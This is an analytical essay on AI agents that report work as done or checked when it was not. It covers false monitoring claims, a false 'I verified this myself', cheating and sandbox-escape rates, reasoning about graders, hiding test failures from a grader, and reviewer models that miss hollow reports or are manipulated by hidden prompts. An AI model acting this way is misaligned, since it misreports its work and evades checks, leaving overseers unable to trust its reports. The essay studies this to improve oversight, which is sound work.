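In one session, a user asked Claude to look after several pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Automatic tests, called CI, run on each change, and Claude was supposed to watch the results and fix any failures until the changes were ready to merge. It gave the watching to sub-agents, separate copies of Claude that each do one job and report back. Its regular updates to the user then included a robot symbol and the words "babysitting CI".

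The user kept finding failures that Claude should have reported. After several complaints, Claude found that its sub-agents had been stopping after a single exchange, even when they reported that they were still checking in the background. It had treated launching a sub-agent as proof that the sub-agent was monitoring. It admitted that its memory files already contained a note describing this problem. It said the main session would do the monitoring from then on, but its next message repeated the same status line.

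The checks Claude then ran read results from the wrong place, so it described failed tests as pending. About a thousand turns later, the user asked whether it was actually babysitting, and it replied, "Honestly — no." Its scheduled checks had lapsed several turns earlier, when the conversation moved to another subject, but it had kept writing "running" in its updates.

The user could not tell from the status line whether Claude was making an honest error by reading the wrong results or not checking at all. Claude also confessed readily and in detail, then made the same false claim again, which weakens the argument that reports of checking that wasn't done are manageable because models confess.

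#### The verification that wasn't one

In the other session, a safety researcher who studies the internal workings of models asked Claude to load a dataset of 27 conversations, each in two versions, and build a way to view them. According to a note that came with the dataset, Claude Haiku 4.5 had generated the text. The researcher doubted this and asked Claude whether it was sure. Claude admitted that it wasn't, and that its only source was one line in the note.

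At the researcher's suggestion, Claude sent a sub-agent to look up the original run. The sub-agent reported that it couldn't connect the run to a model, but guessed that the model was Opus 4.7. In its private reasoning, Claude planned to check the two most important facts itself, but it checked only minor ones. It then told the researcher that Opus 4.7 had generated the conversations and added, "I verified this myself". The researcher eventually asked the colleague who had made the dataset and learned that the model was Haiku 4.5.

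The original note had been right, so the supposed verification replaced a correct label with a wrong one. If the researcher had accepted it, any finding from the dataset would have described the wrong model. A simple comparison with the log might not have exposed the claim, because Claude did run some checks before making it, and someone would have had to notice that those checks were of something else.

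In a third, milder example, a user in a three-day session asked Claude to run a live scan and then confirm that the arithmetic in the resulting billing record was right. Claude overcame several problems to get the scan running, reported with a tick mark that the scan had completed successfully, and asked whether there was anything else. It had not looked at the billing record, even though checking that record was the reason for running the scan.

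Anthropic says that it would not tolerate such behaviour among its staff, and judges that the failures were "relatively similar in type and magnitude to previous models", given the size of the sample. This is hard to reconcile with the diligence tests, in which Opus 4.8 did many times better than its predecessors. The sessions contain only failures that a person noticed and flagged, and Anthropic chose the examples to illustrate the model's shortcomings, so this isn't a careful measurement. But if misreporting in long sessions had fallen sevenfold, one might expect the researchers to have noticed.

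#### Greenblatt's cases

The examples in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* involve older models but follow a similar pattern. In one, Greenblatt asked an AI to set up new development machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the AI said the task was done. He discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines. When he asked about it, the AI clearly recognized that the script had failed.

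In the failed conversion to asynchronous code described earlier, Opus 4.5's report presented the unfinished work as a deliberate "additive approach" that kept the old functions for backward compatibility. Greenblatt then explicitly told the model to remove the old functions and make everything use the new ones. It did only part of this and again didn't mention the rest. He suspects that training had taught the model to avoid changing existing tests or making them fail, because graders punish both, and that keeping the old functions was the easiest way to keep the tests passing.

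He is less confident about a second observation, that models seem to avoid checks that might reveal a flaw in their own work. They write many narrow tests that are likely to pass and don't test the whole program from start to finish, even when he asks them to. An audit report based on such tests can be accurate in every sentence. All 212 tests did pass, but the model chose tests that were unlikely to fail. Comparing the report with the log would not reveal this problem.

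These cases show what performed diligence looks like in practice, but they can't show how common it is, because people remember and write up the sessions that went badly.

### Impossible tasks

Researchers can get a clearer rate by giving a model a task that has no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* creates such tasks from existing sets of coding problems by making the written instructions conflict with the tests, so a model that passes the tests must have broken the instructions, perhaps by deleting a test or writing code that recognises it. The honest response is to report that the task can't be done as described.

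Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from developers' system cards. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. The second figure is more relevant to performed diligence because it measures false claims about the work, which a model can make without cheating. A model that cheats but openly explains how hasn't misled anyone.

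Greenblatt mentions a cheating rate of about 20% for Mythos Preview, similar to that of earlier models, even when it was clearly instructed not to cheat. He found this somewhat alarming because he assumed Anthropic had been trying to lower the rate.

Rates on impossible tasks probably overstate the problem in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. But Bowkis and colleagues note that misbehaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder, and they treat impossible tasks as the extreme case. Automated alignment research would include many tasks near that extreme. An agent and the people reading its report might not know whether the requested result was possible.

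#### More recent models

Results for models from autumn 2026 come from different tests, so they don't directly continue these series. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a start-up that tests models independently. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring 0.8% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both did so 4.1% of the time, and two models from other developers did so more than 50% of the time.

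Anthropic tested whether models would cheat by leaving a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the model. It deliberately weakened the sandbox and set more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1, released about ten weeks earlier. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

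The forum writer peralice (2026), whose group is developing a benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts, reports a less flattering result in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, and nearly all of the cheating occurred in two of the test environments. Opus 5.5, the next most honest model, cheated in about 30%.

| Test | Model | Result |
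|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks, by default | Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% attempted to cheat |
| Impossible coding tasks | GPT-5.5 | 29% falsely claimed completion |
| Impossible tasks, told not to cheat | Claude Mythos Preview | About 20% cheated |
| Gray Swan's scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% exploited the scoring |
| Gray Swan's scenarios | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% exploited the scoring |
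| Gray Swan's scenarios | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% exploited the scoring |
| Gray Swan's scenarios | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% exploited the scoring |
| Weakened sandbox | Claude Mythos 5 | 39% went outside |
| Weakened sandbox | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% went outside |
| Weakened sandbox | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% went outside |
| peralice's benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 10% cheated |
| peralice's benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 30% cheated |

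Cheating rates on Gray Swan's test differ almost 80-fold between developers. This suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models and doesn't automatically come with greater ability. Rates also depend a lot on the test. Opus 5.5 cheated about seven times as often on peralice's benchmark as on Gray Swan's, and Fable 5.2 between two and three times as often.

Cheating and misreporting are also different faults, and one can fall while the other rises. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary of its own tests, which found that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Anthropic's test of code summaries measures much the same failure. So the model with the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's test was, by OpenAI's account, worse than its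 predecessor at reporting known obstacles.

In peralice's results for Fable 5.2, the model's false reports nearly hid its cheating. An automatic grader had marked some attempts as cheating. After skimming them, peralice at first thought the grader was faulty because the model's explanations seemed so honest. A closer look showed that the grader was right and the model had misdescribed its own solutions. The explanations gave numbers slightly different from the ones in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did.

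### Whether the improvement is real

Anthropic warns that its diligence tests are relatively simple "toy" evaluations. Because they are short, they are worse at predicting behaviour in long sessions, where Claude is most likely to fail in these ways. This matches Greenblatt's experience with Opus 4.6, where the trouble tended to begin after roughly 500,000 to 700,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), or several novels' worth. The user who asked about the babysitting was more than 2,700 turns into the session.

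Another limitation of the code-summary test, which Anthropic also points out, is that Anthropic supplied the record, so the model isn't summarising its own work. Reporting failures in someone else's record may be easier than admitting, after hours of work, to having skipped the difficult part. Anthropic still considers the result a real advance and believes the four diligence tests differ significantly from anything in the training data.

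#### Greenblatt's doubts about system cards

Greenblatt is generally sceptical of what system cards say about alignment. Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 led him to expect very well-aligned models, but he found them much less aligned in his own work. He thinks the gap comes partly from his using the models in unusual ways, and partly from Anthropic relying too heavily on its own measures and its staff's experience. He suspects commercial incentives or other biases may account for some of the rest.

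One of his arguments is that developers may be comparing models on work that is not equally hard for them. Models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their ability, and this limit rises with each new model. A fixed test therefore becomes easier, and scores can improve even if new models behave just as badly on work they find hard. A 40-file audit that was too much for one model might be routine for another released a year later, which would show the same fault only on a 400-file audit.

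He also points out that developers work to improve their results on the measures they have, so those results will improve whether or not the underlying behaviour does. But he allows for a simpler explanation, that Anthropic has steadily reduced these faults from a bad starting point and each of its claims of improvement was true.

Anthropic has since become less confident in its assessments of alignment risk. The Opus 4.8 card rated the risk of significant harm from misaligned actions by its models as very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gave the same rating for Fable 5 and found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Anthropic had raised its rating from very low to low by 1 September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models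 had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Those incidents are evidence that an assessment can look sound and still miss important behaviour, though they weren't cases of performed diligence.

Some faults also persist where work is hard to check. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of teams of experts using Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. The model still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research only shallowly connected to the question. A long list of such references can make a report look well researched, and a reader has to know the field to see that the references add little.

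#### Reasoning about the grader

While training Opus 4.8, Anthropic found more cases of the model reasoning about how its work would be graded than it had found in earlier models. In the most interesting cases, the model had not been explicitly told that it was in training and had only hints, such as a bare computer with one usable program or an unusually detailed request.

In one case, a user asked Claude to add a post to a business's social media schedule, with hashtags in the signature and not in the post itself. Claude wondered whether the grader would look for a hashtag in the stored text, then listed what "the grader probably checks" and ticked off each item. In another case, a user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. Claude speculated that the clock in the grader's environment might be wrong and thought about how to satisfy a grader in that situation, without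 asking the user what they meant.

Much of this reasoning led to acceptable work, because the grader rewarded what the user wanted. But an auditor that considers what the grader probably checks might conclude that nobody will ask about the other 34 files. Anthropic acknowledges this concern and says these cases imply that the model, at that stage, saw itself as putting the appearance of success ahead of actual success. Greenblatt had inferred something close to this from the outside.

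The cases come from fairly early in training, and Anthropic saw no clear examples of such open reasoning in the final model. It also reports that misleading claims about success became less common overall. Training may have removed the model's concern with graders, or it may have made the model less likely to write that concern down. Anthropic generally avoids grading a model's private reasoning, but technical errors caused it to do so in about 0.1% of training episodes. This was probably too little to account for the change. The model's actions changed as well as its reasoning, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

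#### Behaving well because it is a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic tested its effect on Opus 4.8 using "realism steering", which alters a model's internal activity to make it more inclined to treat a situation as real. Under this steering, the model showed a modest increase in unprompted deception and important omissions, but no increase in self-preservation or power-seeking.

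Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness was unlikely to have significantly undermined its overall assessment. It also found that the model couldn't reliably distinguish real use from audits based on real coding sessions. Both points are reassuring about scheming, but less so about performed diligence, because hollow reports omit important things. Anthropic's overall conclusion could be right even if its measurements of diligence are somewhat too favourable.

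This problem seems to be growing. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity. Awareness of being tested seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

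The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that this figure is hard to use because Anthropic gives little or no estimate of in what direction, or by how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% might be mostly cases in which the model worked a little more carefully, or it might include cases in which it would otherwise have cheated.

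An experiment by peralice gives a rough idea of how much one model's cheating can fall when it is told that it is being tested. The task contained a shortcut on which Fable 5.2 normally cheated 34% of the time. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. A test of Fable 5.1, the older model, would therefore have given a more accurate idea of what it did when nobody mentioned testing, even though it cheated more.

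The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They come from one task, which peralice chose because the added sentence had been especially revealing in earlier work. The model may also have inferred from the sentence something about what the user wanted, in which case cheating less was a sensible response. Fable 5.2 still exploited weaknesses in the scoring of another task, an ordinary programming problem. Overall, peralice thinks Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and that the real change is in how well it avoids shortcuts that look like traps.

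This matters for the milder view of performed diligence. Sam's optimism rests partly on the idea that models follow habits, which will show up in tests as well as in use. The forum post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* supports both sides of that question. One passage describes apparent-success-seeking as an overpowering urge. Opus will readily agree that its users dislike the behaviour, yet it is almost impossible to get it to act differently, which suggests that it isn't trying to please anyone. Another passage claims that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. Tests should measure the fault fairly well if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, they will underestimate it whenever the model thinks the grader is looking for honesty.

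### A test that could tell the difference

A developer could check whether the improvement is real by taking a random sample of long sessions of real work from two successive models and comparing every process claim with the log. If it is real, the share of false claims should fall by about as much in those sessions as it did in the short tests. If the share falls only in the tests, the fault remains in work the tests don't cover.

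A sample of practical size would be enough. Suppose 1% of sessions with the older model contained a false process claim, and the newer model's rate was lower by the same factor of 7.5 as in the test of code summaries. In 5,600 sessions, the number Anthropic used, the developer would expect about 56 false claims from the older model and seven or eight from the newer one. Chance would be very unlikely to produce such a difference. But a program would have to make the comparison on every session, because people flag only the false claims they notice and would miss the more convincing ones.

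The tasks would also have to get harder as the models improve, or the newer model would look better only because it found the work easier. The developer could run some of the tasks twice, once with a sentence saying that they are part of a test. A model that had become more honest would report its work the same way both times. Fable 5.2 behaved differently in such a comparison, with its rate of cheating falling from 34% to 7%, but that result covers a single task and measures cheating rather than how the model reports its work.

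Testing claims that logs can't confirm, such as claims about what a model considered, would require separate cases in which someone already knows what careful consideration should have found. A model might stop making false claims about which files it opened but keep making them about what it considered. A developer who checked only the logs would then record a large improvement.

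## Whether a second model catches a hollow report

A company with thousands of agents can't have people compare every report with its log, so it will probably ask other models to do much of the reviewing. This restores most of the protection that hollow reports take away if the reviewer model reliably catches them, but if it doesn't, the company gets a second clean report and more misplaced confidence.

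The use of a second model as a reviewer goes back to at least 2024, when OpenAI trained critic models to find bugs that people had deliberately put into code. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, and much of the variation seems to come from how people set up the reviewer.

### What Greenblatt's reviewers missed

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt reports that he routinely used reviewer models on work by Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and that the reviews were usually accurate. When he told a reviewer to be critical of the work and not to trust any existing description of it, the reviewer gave a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward cases. Reviewers often told an agent that its write-up greatly oversold its results. It also often helped to have one model identify an agent's unfinished work and then give that work to a new agent with no memory of the first attempt.

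On harder work, he repeatedly saw agents give the reviewers they launched instructions that led to much less critical reviews. He tentatively attributes this to a general habit of playing down problems. For instance, an auditor that had read six of 40 files might ask its reviewer only whether the report was clear and complete in form.

Write-ups also persuaded reviewers that an agent had achieved something when it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating the agent had used. Without such an instruction, reviewers were much more likely to miss the cheating altogether. He blames both gullible reviewers and authors that exaggerate.

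Reviewers' quality ratings could also be only weakly related to real progress, partly because a run that cheats and overstates its results achieves less but looks better. If a developer has ten agents attempt the same task and keeps the attempt the reviewer rates highest, this could select hollow reports over honest ones.

One case shows that a second model can recognize a problem and still not report it. Greenblatt had several agents work separately on raising a single score, then asked another model to merge their approaches and describe how they differed. One approach blatantly cheated, which made its score look much better. The merging model's summary had enough detail for a careful reader to infer the cheating, but didn't point it out. Greenblatt wasted time having the model merge the approaches and tune the result. When he asked about cheating, the model immediately identified it.

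He had asked this model to merge and describe, not to review, so a proper review might have gone better. But the case shows that a single catch rate combines two steps, noticing a fault and reporting it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a theoretical model of AI audits, gives each step its own probability. It assumes that the chance of reporting a noticed fault is 0.6 for the least independent reviewers to which it gives any credit, and 1.0 for the most independent. At the lower figure, a reviewer that notices 90% of faults could have a catch rate of only 54%.

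Greenblatt also tried to work around the failures with prompts and extra checks that he tailored to each problem. Where the problems were worst, he estimates that these measures resolved one aspect by about 80% and a related one by about 50%. The measures relied on his own judgement, and he thinks a general-purpose system would have done worse. His estimates are one practitioner's impressions of two models on unusually hard tasks, so another user could get quite different results.

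Newer models may give reviewers fewer false claims to catch. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to say it has completed a task when it hasn't. That would help the developer, but it isn't evidence that reviewers have become better at spotting the false claims that remain.

### Two reviews of system cards

Before publishing the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section and asked whether it misrepresented anything or left out an important concern. The model could read many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, which contained most of the staff's discussion of the assessment, and could send sub-agents to look into particular points.

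Mythos Preview judged the draft broadly accurate and found no false statements, but it suggested several improvements. One concerned a pattern in which Opus 4.8 stopped work early and presented this as a principled limitation. Mythos Preview noted that the draft didn't clearly connect users' feedback with evidence staff had reported from the model's internal activity that it was aware of taking a shortcut. The pattern itself was already prominent in internal discussions, so Mythos Preview hadn't discovered it.

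The reviewer's other suggestions were useful too. The draft concluded that the model's reasoning about graders hadn't affected its outward behaviour, but the reviewer pointed out that no test had looked specifically for a model gaming its training. It also recommended confirming that one claim about late training rested on a check of the version Anthropic was releasing. Asking whether someone did the check behind a statement might expose a hollow report. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that better measurements of training-gaming would be desirable. Its system card for Sonnet 5 includes a similar review.

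The same exercise also showed how a review can itself be hollow. Unless Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to avoid earlier reviews, the model found its own review of the previous system card and wrote a very similar one instead of starting from scratch. Anthropic knew this had happened and could correct it, but someone who saw only the new review would have had no reason to doubt it.

In the other case, a member of the public reading the Mythos Preview system card noticed a chart captioned "Dishonesty rate" on which Mythos Preview had the highest value, 80%. The title and surrounding text suggested that the chart showed honesty instead. He uploaded the document to Opus 4.6 and asked whether its charts had any issues. The model flagged this chart first, and also flagged a chart of hallucination rates that appeared to have a similar labelling mistake.

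Opus 4.6 found in one request what Anthropic had apparently missed before publication. But the reader already knew about the first chart, his question directed the model to the charts, and the contradiction was visible on the page. When a model falsely writes "I read all 40 files", its report may contain no contradiction. Neither case gives a catch rate, because nobody knows how many other faults the models overlooked.

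### Whether the reviewer sees the write-up or the record

A reviewer that reads only a finished paper has little chance of detecting false results if the paper is consistent. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) gives the example of ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. A system could invent every ablation result, and a reviewer could not tell from the text alone.

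In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured the difference the record makes. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from start to finish. Some of the faults they saw were close to performed diligence. In one run, Agent Laboratory tested its method on only part of the data it was given, and in another it made up its own dataset to save time. The papers it wrote from these runs did not disclose this.

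To test whether a model could catch such problems, the researchers assembled 200 projects for each of four kinds of fault, half with the fault and half without. Where a fault rarely or never occurred naturally, they added it by hand and changed the logs to match. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
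|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Letting test data leak into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting results by test performance | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor flagged faulty projects hardly more often than sound ones. Its overall accuracy was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the logs and code raised accuracy to 74%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites newer figures from the same team that show a similarly large difference, with 53.7% for the paper alone and 81.5% with the rest of the record.

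These rates give a rough idea of how much assurance a reviewer might restore. In the earlier example, the developer knows that half of all audits cover only six of the 40 files, and so estimates a 5.1% chance of a fault after a clean report. Suppose a reviewer distinguishes hollow audits from thorough ones as well as Luo's auditor distinguished faulty projects from sound ones. Its approval would lower the estimate to 5.0% if it read only the report, and to 3.0% if it also had the log.

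A thorough audit would have brought the risk down to 1.1%, so the reviewer with the log recovers about half of the risk reduction lost to hollow reports. It also wrongly rejects 30% of the thorough audits, and someone has to repeat those audits or investigate the reviewer's objections. Both results could be better for the 40-file program, because a missing command is easier to spot than a badly chosen metric and because Luo's auditor is now an old model.

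Two other studies suggest that access to the record is important. In *FARS* (2026), people compared papers from a fully automated research system with the code, logs and raw outputs. They found mismatches between papers and code, numbers they couldn't trace to any output, and fabricated results, which are hard to spot in a plausible paper. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), researchers checking papers by hand found that one agent, Kimi Code, sometimes reported comparison experiments it had never run. Because people did the checking in both studies, the results show that the evidence is there to find, but not that a reviewer model would find it.

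Models seem able to use a paper's code when they have it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One scientist wrote that a Gemini model had found a computational bias in the code that nobody could have found from the manuscript. Others praised Claude and GPT models for finding discrepancies in code. But nobody had a full list of the faults in the papers, so the share that the models caught is unknown.

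A simple program can do part of the comparison before a reviewer model begins. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examined agents' records and counted cases in which an agent used a tool to re-check its work separately from those in which it only claimed to have checked. It also showed the limits of fixed rules, since between 10% and 85% of the fault events it could classify involved behaviour that the detector's rule could not represent. A reviewer model can interpret a record more flexibly, so the two methods may work best together.

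*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes letting reviewers click on a sentence in a paper to see the code, command and log behind it. It also warns reviewers to distrust text in the project's files, because a comment or README can contain instructions meant to manipulate an AI reviewer. According to one report, 18 research manuscripts contained hidden prompts of this kind.

### Whether the reviewer wrote the report

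It is easy to have an agent review its own work, and some coding agents do this before they submit a change. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how this affects the agent's judgement. They had models write fixes for real software problems and rate whether each fix was correct, then compared the ratings with the results of a test suite. The model rated the fix in the same response in which it wrote it, in its next response, or in a new conversation.

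In a new conversation, the ratings separated good fixes from bad ones almost perfectly. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its previous response, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix together. The model mostly gave higher ratings to its bad fixes, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch.

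The effect appeared in all ten models tested, though not in every task, and it was sometimes much larger. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code that it had written after following a malicious instruction. In a simulation where an AI could leak confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but at 0 when the leak was part of its own earlier conversation. Letting a model reason for longer didn't consistently help.

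The cause was mostly the conversation itself. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code usually moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports a similarly small effect in a separate test by Anthropic. Telling Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript raised the model's ratings by less than 0.2 points out of ten. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed more favouritism.

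Developers can therefore remove much of this leniency by starting the review in a new conversation. They could easily overlook the need to do so, because they usually test reviewers on faulty work from somewhere else. Reviewers in the Khullar experiment scored 0.99 on another model's work, even in the formats that made them lenient towards their own. A developer who tested self-review with planted faults could get an excellent result and then rely on a much worse reviewer in practice.

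Starting a new conversation doesn't remove the blind spots that copies of a model probably share, though. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) gives a small example. Researchers planted faults in models that predict whether a patient will die or become dependent on care. A language model had to find the faults by entering imaginary patients and looking at the predictions, without seeing how the models worked.

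Eight of the faults reversed the effect of a symptom or characteristic, such as age. The auditor had three attempts at each fault and found seven of the eight every time. It never found the other, which had the smallest average effect on the predictions it changed. A purpose-built script found all eight.

The auditor missed the fault in 12.5% of the 24 attempts. If the attempts were independent, only about 0.2% of faults would be expected to survive all three reviews, but one of the eight did. Eight faults are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is consistent with a model mostly repeating its own mistakes when it reviews the same work again. A reviewer from another developer might have different blind spots, though models trained on similar data could still share some.

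Anthropic's main behavioural audit of Opus 4.8 has a similar limitation. Two models, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7, each probed Opus 4.8 in about 1,300 scenarios, and Anthropic says they generally agreed. Their agreement makes it less likely that one investigator's quirks distorted the results, but it is weaker evidence against a mistake that Claude models share, because both investigators are Claude models.

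### What the reviewer is asked to look for

Asking the reviewing model a specific question seems to help a lot. Greenblatt's reviewers found cheating more often when he told them what kind to look for, and the merging model named it as soon as he asked. Luo and colleagues also gave their auditor a specific question each time, along with rules for detecting that fault. Their catch rates therefore don't show what a model would find if simply asked to review a project.

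Tests of auditing agents can give even stronger hints. *AuditBench* (2026) tests whether agents can discover hidden behaviours that researchers have trained into models. One of its prompts tells the auditor that "There IS a planted quirk" and that its job is to find it. To succeed, the auditor must identify the core of the behaviour. This is a fair test of how well an auditor can search, but an auditor told this can't honestly stop and write a clean report. In a real audit it can, and performed diligence begins with that option.

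A developer can ask the reviewer to check each process claim against the log, which is a specific question that doesn't require knowing what went wrong. The reviewer can also judge whether the logged checks were the right ones, which a simple program can't do. Judging this was the difficulty in the session where Opus 4.8 wrote "I verified this myself".

Specific questions help less with faults that nobody has thought of, and they can increase false alarms. In Luo's results, the auditor with logs caught the most faults when it looked for unsuitable benchmarks, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the sound projects. A developer who receives that many warnings may start to ignore them or ask another model to sort them.

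### When authors learn to get past reviewers

A reviewer that works well on ordinary reports may work less well once agents adapt to it. Greenblatt noticed this even without further training. Some of his projects ran under a system that periodically reviewed its own work and used the reviews to decide what to do next. When a separate reviewer assessed one of these projects, its judgement seemed somewhat worse than usual. He presumes that the system had optimised the work to do well in its own reviews, and that this carried over to the separate reviewer.

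Anthropic's monitoring caught a more direct attempt. In a case that Anthropic describes as very rare, an automated grader kept sending Opus 4.8 a message to continue because some tests were still failing. The model opened the script that produced the message and concluded that the failures didn't reflect the quality of its solution. The grader saw only a limited part of the record, and the model worked out a way to keep signs of the failures out of that part.

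Research on AI peer review has found similar weaknesses. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites the BadScientist experiment, in which a system fabricated papers designed to win over AI reviewers. In the most successful set-up, the reviewers accepted 82% of them. In another study, changing a paper's rhetoric but not its content altered the scores AI reviewers gave it. An agent that learned from such scores could raise them by writing more persuasively, without doing any more checking.

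I think the main reason today's catch rates may not last is that a company that uses a reviewer to find hollow reports will be tempted to train its agents on the reviewer's verdicts too. The agents may then learn only to pass the review. The risk is greatest if the reviewer reads only the write-up, because the easiest way to pass is then to improve the write-up. Greenblatt also points out that detecting poor work doesn't by itself produce good work, so a developer with an excellent reviewer could still end up with many rejected audits.

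### An experiment that would settle it

No study described here tests a reviewer on naturally occurring hollow reports while varying all four of these conditions. Luo and colleagues varied what the auditor could see, but always named the fault. Khullar and colleagues varied the conversation, but had models rate short pieces of code rather than reports on long jobs. They also caution that their datasets and prompts were simple.

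A developer could run the missing experiment with the logs it already has. It would again start with long sessions of real work in which people had used the logs to establish which process claims were false. Reviewer models would then judge the same reports with or without the log. The reviewer would be either a copy of the model that wrote the report or a model from another company, and it would get either a general request or an instruction to check each process claim. Every report could go through all eight combinations, because a model can start each review with no memory of the others.

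To measure the effect of adaptation, the developer would need a second set of reports from agents that had trained against a reviewer. By the usual statistical standards, about 58 hollow reports in each set would be enough to distinguish a 50% catch rate from a 75% one. If 1% of ordinary sessions contain a false process claim, collecting the 58 for the first set would take about 5,800 sessions. The developer would also need a similar number of honest reports to measure false alarms, and logs of what the reviewers did, since a reviewer can skip most of the record and still write that it read everything.

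The most informative result would be the catch rate for adapted authors when the reviewer has the full log. If that rate stayed above 90% with few false alarms, AI review could restore most of what hollow reports remove, at least for claims that a log can confirm. If the catch rate was high for ordinary authors but fell towards the false-alarm rate for adapted ones, a reviewer would be useful only as long as developers kept its verdicts out of training.

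## What automated alignment research has produced so far

When a separate program can measure what an agent produced, a developer has less need to trust the agent's report or to find a good reviewer for it. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme have published two studies in which agents did well on alignment problems that could be measured this way. Agents have done much worse on open research questions, where an expert has to judge the work.

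### Learning from a weak teacher

In the first study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weaker model labels the training examples, some of them wrongly, and a good method gets the strong model to do better than its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AIs more capable than they are.

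The study's score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's result − weak teacher's result) / (best possible result − weak teacher's result)

The best possible result is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and correct labels would bring the strong model to 80%. A method that brings it to 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap, so its PGR is 0.75.

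The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared findings and code through a forum, reached 0.97 in five days. The copies worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in total.

The best method also worked on two tasks that the agents hadn't optimised it for. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a PGR of 0.94 for judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 for judging code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, they found no statistically significant improvement. They suspect this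 was partly because their set-up was simple, but they also note that agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they are given. The 0.97 is therefore good evidence about one pair of small models, but weaker evidence about weak-to-strong training in general.

#### How the agents gamed the score

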